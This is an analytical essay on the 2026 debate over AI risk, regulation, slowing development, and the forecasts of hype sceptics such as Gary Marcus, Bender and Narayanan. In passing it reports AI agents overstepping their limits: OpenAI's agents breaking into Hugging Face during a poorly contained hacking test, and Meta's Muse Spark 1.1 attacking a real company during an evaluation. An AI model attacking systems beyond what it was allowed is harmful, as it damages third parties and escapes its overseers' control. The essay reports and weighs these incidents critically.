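Other executives with comparable stakes in AI warn of the danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei published his essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Musk's AI company had raised $20 billion in a single funding round, and Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from him. *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, from International Business Times Australia, reports that Altman said on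 the day of the essay that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it would be "ill-advised" amid the safety concerns. Karpf adds that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, so the warnings may not be selfless either. Because executives with fortunes in AI are on both sides, their financial interests do not show who is right, and the arguments have to be tested separately.

### Are forecasts of doom unscientific?

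Klein asked Huang about Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang answered that the number did not come from research, and that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". He has a point, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and Hinton himself told CNN in August that such estimates amount to a "wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Andreessen raised a similar objection in 2023, when he asked what testable hypothesis the warnings contained and what would falsify it.

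Huang also calls the doomsayers' track record "horrible". His example is Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists, which proved wrong, according to Dina (2026) in *'Don't ship the product'*. The mistake is a fair reason to doubt Hinton's timing, but his forecast was about jobs. Forecasts of human extinction can't build a good track record, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one.

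The best reply is that 0% is also a forecast, and a much more confident one than Hinton's. Without the evidence to calculate the risk, nobody can rule it out. Huang also makes bold predictions about his own business. In *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, the Chinese financial journalist 董 reports that Huang told Klein the world may need a billion times more computing than before, and that supply would not overtake demand within the next two or three years.

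A very small chance of extinction differs greatly from zero, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people means eight million deaths on average. Huang could answer that anyone can make up a one-in-a-thousand chance of anything, and that governments cannot act on every made-up risk. That is a serious problem for arguments that rest only on the probability of extinction.

Many safety rules do not depend on a risk of extinction, however. California's law covers far smaller disasters, and the attack on Hugging Face has made some of those easier to imagine. Hubinger's estimate also covers the decade to 2036, so Huang could be right about 2030 without refuting it.

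### Do existing laws already suffice?

Huang attributes the Hugging Face attack to two engineering failures: OpenAI did not isolate its agents properly during testing, and it did not make clear to them which ways of reaching their objective were off limits. He believes that engineers can fix both problems, and that laws on product liability and on breaking into computers already give companies a reason to fix them. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verifying its chips and 20% into designing them, whereas most AI labs put 80% into making their models more capable. He expects the balance at the labs to flip.

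Huang said that if a lab could not contain its experiments at all, "we have to shut the labs down", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*. CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast* reports that he would "absolutely add more regulation" for self-driving cars if something were missing. He also backs outside safety auditors.

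Zuckerberg also argues that market pressure will make companies compete to build trustworthy agents, because people will not want ones that ignore their instructions. His main example, described in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026), is that Meta delayed the release of its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to wait.

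Huang, Zuckerberg and Amodei agree that outsiders should check AI systems, and a lab that adopted Huang's 80/20 split would do far more than California's law requires. They disagree about whether anyone should be able to force a lab to take such measures before it causes harm.

Liability is a weak deterrent against very large disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $50 billion. The company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion, and it has a financial reason to spend only a tenth as much on prevention as the danger would justify. This is true even if the courts work perfectly, and after an extinction no one would be left to bring a case.

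The law on hacking has a different gap. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, but OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. A civil claim might be easier, and Huang could test this because Nvidia bought Hugging Face for $13 billion in September. Even a successful claim would probably be small, because courts award damages for harm that happened and not for near misses. Amodei was alarmed by what a stronger system with the same faults could do, but he concedes that this attack did minimal economic damage.

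Whether companies can hold back on their own is harder to judge. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Huang rejected this, saying "these are companies with agency" and that nobody was forcing them to launch untested products. Meta's delay supports him, as does OpenAI's pause of a little over two weeks in training its GPT-6 Astra model, reported in The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* But these delays were short, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would hold back for a year while its rivals kept going. Meta's precautions also didn't prevent every failure. In early August its Muse Spark 1.1 model attacked a real company during an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, according to Punto Informatico's *Mark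 Zuckerberg*.

Huang also accuses the labs of wanting to escape existing laws, which is partly true. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could legally agree on limits, though Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for one. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that some AI firms, which he did not name, asked for protection from liability. Huang is right to oppose a liability shield, because it would weaken the incentive that he and Zuckerberg rely on. An antitrust waiver is different, because without one a joint slowdown may be illegal. Tom's Hardware reports that several labs already face an antitrust lawsuit over their agreement to slow down.

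### Does delay cost lives?

Andreessen's charge of murder is an extreme way to put a reasonable thought. If AI will one day cure diseases, any delay means that some people will die who would otherwise have lived. Amodei feels the force of this argument but still wants to slow down. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

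Rough arithmetic shows why both men's positions are coherent. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to six million more deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it loses if it lowered the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by more than 0.075 percentage points. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of over 10% will find that easy to believe, while someone who agrees with Huang that the chance is zero will expect the delay to cause six million deaths with no benefit.

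The calculation favors critics of delay by assuming that cures arrive a full year late. Hospitals and drug companies could keep using existing models during a slowdown, and clinical trials take years in any case. It also assumes that researchers would use the time well, which helps Amodei's case. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models are a "gold mine" for safety research, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

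Economic growth involves the same trade-off with lower stakes. Huang estimates that AI has created more than half a million jobs in the last few years, and Zuckerberg expects it to spread prosperity as earlier technologies did. A slower pace would postpone some of those gains, but lost growth, unlike a catastrophe, can be made up later. Huang himself accepts some limit on speed, and Amodei could agree with how he put it to CBS: "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should."

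### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

Zuckerberg wrote in August that any policy delaying American models by even a month could seriously damage American leadership and let foreign models pull ahead. Trump makes the same argument, and OpenAI made it in March 2025, when it warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines this reasoning at length. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. He accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing, and asks whether dropping safety rules would deliver the security that its supporters promise. In his view it would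 do so only if three assumptions held:

- **A lead lasts.** Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly. The gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.
- **Rules slow companies down a lot.** He argues that clear rules can speed up development by reducing uncertainty, and cites research on environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness.
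- **Racing makes a country safer overall.** He thinks that it does the reverse. In the near term it would leave countries open to cyberattacks and machine-made disinformation, later it would help small groups to build biological weapons, and eventually it would bring systems that nobody can control.

The first of these replies is the most important. If the American lead is only a few months, it is worth less, because a rival will soon have the same abilities. But a one-month delay also uses up a larger share of a short lead, so a supporter of racing could argue that a country therefore has more reason not to waste it. Abiri's figures also measure the gap in scores between models, which may hide a larger gap in what the best systems can do.

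His second reply relies on a comparison with environmental rules, which, as he acknowledges, are the subject of most research on regulation and innovation. A car factory has years to adapt to an emissions standard, and it remains largely unknown whether testing requirements would slow AI developers, or by how much. The third reply is persuasive about weapons that anyone could use, because a biological weapon built with an American model would be just as dangerous to Americans even if the United States were winning the AI race.

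The China argument is strongest against a unilateral halt, which Amodei does not propose. The United States could well lose its lead during a long pause that China did not join, and nothing in Abiri's evidence rules this out. The argument is weakest against laws like California's, because publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident takes little time away from training.

Huang's position on China is awkward. He agrees with Trump that AI needs no additional guardrails, and Trump's main reason is America's lead over China. Yet Huang also objects to the federal ban on selling Nvidia's most advanced chips there, even though those chips would help Chinese companies catch up. He responds that American firms should "compete for the world". He also said he wanted to talk to President Xi Jinping about global standards for AI, and that same month American and Chinese officials were discussing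 a system for notifying each other about AI safety problems. If such agreements are possible, the two countries have an alternative to racing. Coxon complained that excessive fear of China was being used to justify moving faster.

### Does fear make AI less safe?

Huang's most unusual argument is that warnings of catastrophe make one more likely. On the January podcast he said that 90% of the messaging was about the end of the world and was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. Gizmodo objected that he never explained how spending more on AI makes anyone safer. One plausible explanation, based on Amodei's "gold mine" remark, is that if researchers learn about safety by studying capable systems, money that builds those systems also pays for part of the safety research.

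The evidence that fear has driven investors away is weak. Huang told Klein that $500 billion of venture capital had gone into companies built around AI in the previous six months, a period full of warnings. Investors might have spent even more without the warnings, but the industry does not obviously lack money. The labs themselves decide how much effort goes to safety, and Huang estimates that they put about 80% of their effort into capability. The alarm in September pushed them somewhat toward safety, since Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit outside evaluators.

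His argument about careers is stronger. In May he warned that the country could end up short of software engineers if graduates avoid the field because they expect AI to take the work, and he cited data from the job site Indeed showing rising demand for engineers. But this is an argument against careless predictions of unemployment, and a person can doubt those predictions and still fear a loss of control.

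Public hostility also threatens the data centres that Nvidia's sales depend on. Huang told CBS that this hostility arose because the industry had started building before it talked to the people who lived nearby, not because of doomsayers. "I would say we're sorry we didn't come talk to you sooner", he said.

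## What do critics who expect the hype to fade argue, and how have their forecasts done?

Hype sceptics have less faith in AI than Jensen Huang, who dismisses warnings of extinction but expects the technology to remake the economy. Some say language models will stop improving, or at least cannot lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth and flexibility of a human mind. Others say investors have put in far more money than they will get back, and that the boom will end in a crash. More moderate critics think AI will matter a great deal but will change society over decades, as electricity did.

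People often treat these claims as one, though any of them could be true without the others. Models could stop improving and still make a lot of money if companies found enough uses for existing ones, or they could keep improving while their makers went bankrupt. The claim about capability matters most for AI safety policy, because a model can be dangerous without being profitable or widely used.

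### Can language models reach general intelligence?

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued since 1998 that neural networks tend to fail when a task differs from the examples they learned from. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Marcus thinks such models therefore imitate well but will always make things up, however much data they get.

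He mainly disputes scaling, the belief that more data and computing power reliably produce smarter models. In an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society in London, described by R&D World, he compared the "scaling laws" behind this belief to Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on each chip. He said that both are observed patterns and that Moore's law ran out. He pointed out that Meta's Llama 4 had fallen below the expected curve and that GPT-5, after years of promises from Sam Altman, was "just okay". Marcus (2025) had already declared in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after about half a trillion dollars of investment.

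The word "pure" matters because Marcus does not think AGI is impossible. He favours "neurosymbolic" systems, which he proposed in a March 2022 article, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". These combine neural networks with the explicit rules of ordinary programming. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) reports his claim that companies have quietly built such hybrids since late 2023. He thinks they won't admit it out of pride, and because a simple story makes it easier to raise money.

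Some evidence supports him. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the more than 500,000 lines of code behind Claude Code, its programming assistant. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. But a count of lines exaggerates the role of the rules, because a model's abilities lie in its learned numbers, not in lines of code. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for companies, notes that the surrounding program manages permissions, tools and memory but contains no knowledge of the subject at hand. In the "expert systems" of the 1980s, the most successful products of the older approach, the rules contained the specialist's knowledge.

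If Marcus is right about hybrids, his argument also becomes less reassuring, because AI could keep advancing after language models alone stop improving if programmers can overcome the models' limits with ordinary code.

Marcus seems to accept this. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, published two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Marcus (2026) wrote that machines would presumably become superintelligent eventually. He defended Coxon against false rumours and considered him a good witness to what people at the labs believe, but he rejected the prediction of extinction by 2030. He does not think machines are trying to take over or will try soon, and he complained that nobody has explained in detail how a superintelligence that wanted to kill every person would do it. He thought the best attempt was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 bestseller by the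 safety advocates Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but that the book was weakest on this point. He added that safety advocates underestimate humanity and know nothing about how wars work.

Yudkowsky's usual answer is that a novice can be sure of losing to a chess champion without being able to predict the moves. This is a good reply to the demand for a detailed plan, but it works only if the contest resembles chess, where the better player nearly always wins. Wars also depend on distance, supplies and luck. Marcus's objection is strongest against predictions of complete annihilation and much weaker against predictions of a disaster that kills a million people. He says that AI carries many real risks.

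Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, is more categorical about the technology. He argued the same week, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible, and that larger language models would not be nearly enough. The labs expect their models to write better versions of themselves, which Newport calls a story that Silicon Valley futurists have told since the 1960s. But an old idea can still be right, and Dario Amodei wrote a few days later that AI was already helping to build its successors. Newport would have to show that this help will stop improving AI before AI becomes dangerous, and his essay offers little argument for that.

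Yet Newport wants someone to intervene in the labs. He blames the Hugging Face attack on recklessness. He says OpenAI took the kind of agents that millions of programmers use with few problems, removed restrictions, added dangerous features and ran them in a poorly contained environment, all to do well on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the motorway in the hope that one will go long enough without crashing to win a contest. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from the labs. The two can overlap in law, because California's SB 53 counts a costly enough cyberattack by an unsupervised AI as a catastrophe.

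### Do language models understand anything?

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a deeper objection in *The AI Con* (2025), that "AI" is a marketing term that lumps together unrelated kinds of automation. They call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". They argue that a language model has only data about which words occur together, and that readers supply the meaning.

Bender and Alexander Koller had set out the reasoning in a 2020 paper, *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who talk over an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and starts to impersonate one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks. A year later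 Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors described language models as "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability.

The octopus thought experiment is a good argument that text alone does not give a system our kind of understanding. But it has done badly as a forecast of what such systems could do, since current models answer many practical questions that no one has asked them before.

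The journalist Jesse Singal argues that whether AI understands anything matters little for its effect on society. In *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article* (March 2026), he accused Bender and Hanna of letting moral outrage affect their view of whether AI is useful. As an example, he cited Bender's advice that the writer Robert Wright ask a librarian, not a chatbot, for a first explanation of why Rome fell. Osita Nwanevu replied to Singal that thinking does matter, because it determines whether AI can be a doctor or only a doctor's tool. Nwanevu has a point about jobs that demand judgement. But Singal is closer to the truth on safety policy, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they understood what they were doing.

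Bender and Hanna disagree with Marcus more than their shared reputation suggests. He wants to build general intelligence with better methods, but they reject that goal. They also disagree with Newport, who thinks language models could become steadily more useful if the labs behaved responsibly.

### The mathematics of 2026

In December 2025, Cole Donovan, a former White House science official, complained in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* about massive investment in "fancy predictive text models that are bad at math" (Donovan, 2025). He was plainly wrong within a year, though many people would have agreed with him when he wrote it.

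In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős, and in September the company solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that a single model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from one prompt each, and used an average of three hours of computing per solution.

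Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) explains the four questions checkers had to settle: whether the formal statement matches the real hypothesis, whether the code runs, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. A day later the Lean community confirmed the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his blog post "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis".

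Others besides the sceptics also failed to predict this. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050. Superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in past predictions, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

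Marcus has explained most fully why this did not change his mind. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but discounted it for several reasons. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and the proof, which runs to 250,000 pages when written out, had yet to yield any new technique. The proof also depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of checked mathematics that people had spent years building. Medicine, business and robotics have no comparable tools. He compared the proof to IBM computer Deep Blue's 1997 win over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which did not lead to much else.

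The point about Alpöge's guidance holds for this proof, but most of the October results needed only a prompt. Alpöge also said that near the end Claude "far outpaced" him. The Deep Blue comparison is even weaker, because IBM's machine could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and drafts letters.

His argument about checking is much better. In mathematics, a computer can check at once whether a proof works, so a model can try again and again. Nobody can check a business strategy or a diagnosis that way. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods which rely on checking would help mathematics more than other fields, and that prediction has proved correct. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) acknowledged in October that the new system might be a real step towards AGI or might have no generality at all, and objected that OpenAI had published too little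 for anyone to know.

Safety advocates draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. In a comment printed by Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods should make AI very good at anything that can definitely be tested, including making better AI. Much therefore depends on how testable AI research is. It is more testable than medicine, because a new training method either improves a model's scores or does not. But large experiments take weeks and are expensive, and a better score does not always mean a better model. Hacking is more testable still, since an attacker knows at once when a break-in has worked. An AI that excelled only at things a computer can check could still be very dangerous, even though it would fall well short of general intelligence.

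### Are the models reliable?

Marcus's critics base their simplest argument on test scores. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, on which the best model at the time scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. Fable had tools, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too large for models to have stopped improving in early 2025.

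Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), which researchers at Google published in November, tested models on 544 questions that people find easy. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. The average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

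Small error rates matter in long tasks because the errors compound. If a job has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 97% of the time, it will finish the job without a mistake only about 54% of the time. That assumes nobody catches the mistakes along the way, but companies now wrap their models in code that is partly meant to catch them. Infobae's columnist says that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps would lose its way.

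Unreliable AI can still be dangerous. Unreliability does limit some uses, since few hospitals will let a system act alone if it fails one time in seven. But an attacker can fail many times and still do damage. An agent that breaks into one of every hundred companies it tries is a serious threat to all of them, even if it is a poor tool by Marcus's standards. Unreliable systems also do things that nobody asked for. Marcus himself sees unreliability as a reason for regulation, though others take it as a reason to stop worrying.

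### Marcus's scorecard

Unlike most people in this argument, Marcus publishes dated forecasts and reviews them later. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) correctly predicted with high confidence that AGI would not arrive that year. Elon Musk had wrongly guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. In December 2025, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions as correct.

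However, he graded his own forecasts, and some left a lot of room for judgement. One of his findings for 2025 was that "many would agree" that scaling had reached diminishing returns, which is an easy standard to meet. Predicting that a revolution will not happen within twelve months is also fairly safe. Such forecasts are weak evidence about the next ten years, the period that worries most safety advocates.

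Longer bets are more informative. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (June 2022), Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Musk to a bet on his forecast of AGI by 2029. Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a different bet with Marcus at the end of 2024. Their article, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000.

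On 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks in his bet. That was hard to defend by December. One task is to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check, with little or no human help, and Claude and Alpöge produced 17 million lines of checked proof in November. Another is to make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that one of OpenAI's October results would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal, the nearest equivalent in mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize. The judges may still decide that neither task has been solved, since the first covers arbitrary proofs and the second specifies a Nobel Prize. Several other tasks, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, seem further off, and Marcus could easily win his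 bet even if AI had become dangerous in the meantime.

The most general forecast among sceptics was that the hype would die down. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 be the year that the AI industry stops crowing* noted that companies were dropping the term AGI, and suggested they had realised that language models could not reach it. But in the spring OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI, and by September the White House and the labs were at odds over superintelligence.

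### Will the boom collapse?

Ed Zitron has made the financial case at the greatest length. In *The Hater's Guide to the AI Bubble* (2025) he calculated that five of the largest technology companies would spend more than $560 billion on AI infrastructure in two years and take in about $35 billion of revenue from it. Marcus agrees, arguing that few AI companies other than Nvidia make a profit, and that none has much of a technical advantage that rivals can't copy, which makes it hard to charge high prices. In *KI-Kritiker Gary Marcus*, a German newspaper interview, Stephan says worldwide investment has passed three trillion dollars, and Marcus predicts that investors will lose a great deal of it.

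The benefit to customers is also in doubt. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. This is the sceptics' best single figure, but it measures how many companies benefit, not by how much, so it could stay flat while those companies' gains grow. Competition can also push companies to pass their savings on to their own customers, which helps the economy without raising profits.

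Zitron's record is harder to score than Marcus's. In *How Does OpenAI Survive?* (July 2024), he argued that OpenAI could last more than two years only if it raised money at an unprecedented pace and made technical breakthroughs that cut its costs and created new uses. More than two years later, OpenAI is still in business. It raised money on that scale and its models gained new uses, so Zitron can argue that his conditions were roughly right, though events didn't show them to be as unlikely as he made them sound.

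Share prices did fall in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq index lost 5.5% on 5 November alone, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, and an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. This was a serious correction but far from a collapse, and Anthropic still held the largest share offering in history on 19 November.

A forecast of a crash can be tested only if it defines a crash. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) defined it by revenue instead of share prices. One of their criteria is that Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026. Remmelt, who bet on a crash, gave himself only about a one in four chance of winning. Marcus, who bet against it, put Remmelt's chance at about 4%.

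### What would a crash show?

Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq lost nearly 80% of its value. Pets.com, which sold dog food online at a loss, went public in February 2000 and was closing down by November. Anyone who had predicted that investors in internet companies would lose their money was right, but it would have been a bad mistake to conclude that the internet had stopped improving or that people would lose interest in it. The number of users worldwide grew from roughly 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005.

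A share price reflects the profits investors expect, and those can vanish even as a product gets better. Suppose competition cuts the price of some AI task from a dollar to ten cents, and customers order five times as many in response. The industry's revenue halves and its shares crash, although people are now getting five times as much work out of the models. Higher interest rates, or too many data centres built at once, could also make the shares crash without making any model worse.

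A crash that cut off investors' money would probably slow progress, because the labs use that money to pay for training. Language models might then seem to have reached their limit. The dot-com bust is an imperfect guide to what would be left, because bankrupt telephone companies left behind fibre-optic cables that lasted for decades, whereas AI chips go out of date in a few years. But the existing models would remain, along with whatever dangers they pose. Testing new models is a better way to find out whether capability has stalled than watching the market, since the Riemann proof came in the same month as the worst of the selling.

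### Will change come slowly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades", and their argument does not depend on models ceasing to improve or investors losing money. In *AI as Normal Technology* they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process of adoption, in which organisations rearrange their work. They compare AI to electricity. American factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners replaced the one large motor that had taken over from the steam engine with a motor for each machine, and redesigned the building around them. On catastrophic risk, they think the world has work to do but is on track, and they would rather make society more resilient and spread the technology than restrict it.

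Radiology fits their account well. Nine or ten years ago, Geoffrey Hinton advised that we stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did then. The wider job market has also been calmer than some executives predicted. Futurism's *AI Expert Says It's Time to Stop Freaking Out About AI* describes an article in which Marcus cites Anthropic researchers who found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI. He also mentions Klarna, a payments company that replaced customer-service staff with AI and reversed the decision after 11 months. Economic statistics so far fit the critics' account too. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's updated estimates of American productivity in August 2026 were weak. The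 writer Freddie deBoer has argued that the internet's promised boom in growth never arrived either.

These facts support a slow start, but Narayanan and Kapoor claim more than that. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that they go from "the effects arrive gradually" to "AI is like earlier technologies" without justification. The effects of a very unusual technology might also be gradual at first.

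Slow adoption is also less of a safeguard against catastrophic risk. It protects society from harms that come through adoption, such as sudden mass unemployment or a bad medical AI system in every hospital, but not from a model that causes harm from inside the laboratory. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them.

In a lecture in Seoul on 9 July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct unless some discontinuity occurs, and explained why he was not worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Two months later Amodei wrote that something like this had begun. Amodei may be mistaken, or the effect may be modest. But the two men now disagree about a factual question that outsiders could check if the labs published how much AI speeds up their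 research.

### Who has changed their mind?

Marcus's best-known convert, Richard Sutton, changed his mind before the mathematics results of 2026. Sutton, a pioneer of training by reward, had written an influential essay, "The Bitter Lesson", arguing that methods which exploit more computing power win in the end. By the time of Marcus's Royal Society lecture, Sutton had turned against language models, though not against AI in general, and had praised Marcus for making the case against them first.

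Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. They wrote that if one product update can change someone's view of where AI is going, that view had little evidence behind it. Marcus, by contrast, lists GPT-5 among his successful forecasts. By Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, a single AI success should not settle much either, but there were hundreds in the autumn of 2026.

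The people who have moved away from the sceptics' view mostly never held it firmly. Altman said in September 2026 that a year earlier he had not thought the industry was on a short path to superintelligence, but that now it might be. He has a company to promote, so his change of mind is weak evidence. Singal, who has no such stake, wrote in December that he had become much less sympathetic to the sceptics since March, because he uses Claude every day and its progress had astonished him. He added that he had no idea whether AI shares were in a bubble and did not think it mattered to the larger question.

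Some sceptics instead looked for a way to reject the evidence. According to Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale*, a woman who describes herself as a physics graduate student claimed on the day of Alpöge's announcement to have found a possibly fatal flaw in the Riemann proof, and accounts with large followings spread the claim. She kept insisting on it after the organisations behind Lean and mathlib had declared their full confidence in the proof. Marcus responded better, accepting the result within two days and arguing about what it meant.

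## When do hype sceptics help the industry, and when do they oppose it?

Hype sceptics often make two political complaints about warnings of catastrophe. They say the warnings advertise the product, because only a very powerful machine could end the world. They also say the warnings distract from the harm AI is already doing to people. Both complaints could be right even if the sceptics are wrong about what AI can do. Industry leaders who oppose safety policy also use these complaints, although most of the sceptics who make them want tighter control of the industry.

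### Do warnings of catastrophe sell AI?

Eight days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. He calls this "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that feeds the excitement about its target, according to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026). O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that a company can persuade investors to overlook ordinary measures such as profit if it seems to be building humanity's last invention, and he thinks this is why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI.

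Seymour also thinks the warnings give companies an excuse to race. The argument is that if careful companies slowed down, less careful ones would overtake them, so the careful ones must go faster. Anthropic and OpenAI have reasoned this way. But in September 2026 Dario Amodei cited the same danger to argue for slowing down, and Sam Altman agreed with him.

Gary Marcus's *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026) argues that people who wanted to slow AI down sped it up, and it blames independent safety advocates more than executives. In his view, by insisting that language models would soon change the world, they gave the companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the nation's survival depended on these models. His example is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Amodei resisted the use of his company's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous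 drones without human control. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, rejected his terms and signed a contract with OpenAI instead. Marcus suspects that Hegseth was so aggressive partly because of the hype.

This is a guess about one official's motives, and the Pentagon might have wanted a useful tool regardless of what anyone had said about extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical analysis from 2025, offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT is the more likely cause of the investment and that the faster development that followed made more people worry about catastrophe.

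Marcus's version at least doesn't require anyone to be lying. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, likewise found well-meaning experts at AI risk conferences, not "cynics and frauds", though he thought their evidence was flimsy. A warning can also be both true and good for sales. When a drug company says its painkiller is strong enough to kill, the claim appeals to some buyers, but the overdose risk is real.

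The claim that warnings about AI are marketing is just as useful to people who sell AI. Jensen Huang made it two days after Coxon resigned. Nvidia has prospered while he has dismissed the warnings, so a firm can profit from AI without them.

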